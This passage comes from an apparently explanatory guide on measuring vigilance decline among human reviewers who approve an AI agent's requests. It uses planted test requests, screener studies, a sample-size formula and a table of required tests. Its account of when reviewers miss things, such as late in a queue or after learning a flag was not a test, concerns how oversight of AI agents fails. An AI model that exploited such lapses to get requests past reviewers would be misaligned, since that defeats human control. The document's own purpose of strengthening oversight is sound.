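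Comparing individuals also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Reaching 0.8, the reliability they recommend before a score has consequences for anyone, took 214 tests on average. At one test per 50 requests, each reviewer would have to handle 10,700 requests to complete 214 tests.

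Employers may act on scores before then. The European Union requires extra training for screeners with low scores, and some airports reward or penalize staff based on their scores. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to raise their scores. A single miss is weak evidence, since even a good reviewer will sometimes miss a test.

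Planted tests can also create a false sense of safety. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who reports a threat and learns that it wasn't planted may wrongly assume the bag is safe. In an approval queue, a reviewer who flags a request and learns that it wasn't a test should take that to mean the request needs a closer look.

### Measuring a team's own decline

A team can use test items to find out whether its reviewers' decisions get worse as they work through a queue. Each item should look like the agent's normal requests and do nothing if someone approves it. Anthropic did this by changing only the text of a prompt. The software can show the real request after the test, so that the reviewer decides on it separately.

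The software should place the tests at random, with equal numbers in the early and late parts of the queue, and use the same set of items in both. Otherwise the late tests might be harder than the early ones. For every request, including the ordinary ones, it should record the position, the answer and how long the request was open. A colleague can then check which of the rejected ordinary requests were sound, which the team needs to know to calculate a false alarm rate.

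Before looking at any results, the team should write down what counts as early and late, which outcome it will compare, how many tests it will run and how it will handle batches that a reviewer abandons. Everyone should get queues of the same length, and the analysis should compare each reviewer's late answers with their own early ones, so that differences between reviewers don't look like a decline. The team could copy the regression in Buser and colleagues' field study, which regresses each answer on time into the session, workload, the interaction of the two, time of day and days since the study began, with a separate baseline for each screener and session. It could also add queue position. The term for days could pick up habituation.

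The number of tests depends on the size of the decline. With catch rates p₁ early and p₂ late, and p̄ as their average, the number needed in each part of the queue is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies it to the fall in Anthropic's experiment, to a fall half as large, and to the fall that would occur if a reviewer with d′ = 2 changed threshold in a similar way to the English mammogram readers.

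| Catch rate, early to late | Tests needed early and late | Requests at one test per 50 | Nights at 200 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17% to 5% | 105 each | 10,500 | 53 |
| 17% to 11% | 525 each | 52,500 | 263 |
| 84% to 79% | 950 each | 95,000 | 475 |

One person's log will therefore rarely be enough to answer the question, unless the decline is as steep as Anthropic's and the person reviews 200 requests a night for months. Ten reviewers could collect 10,500 requests in about a week, but repeated answers from the same person aren't fully independent, so the team should plan to collect somewhat more. Planting tests more often would also be faster, but it would change the behavior the team is trying to measure. At one test per ten requests, 11% of the queue would be bad instead of 2%, and reviewers who see dangerous requests that often are likely to be stricter than on an ordinary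 night.
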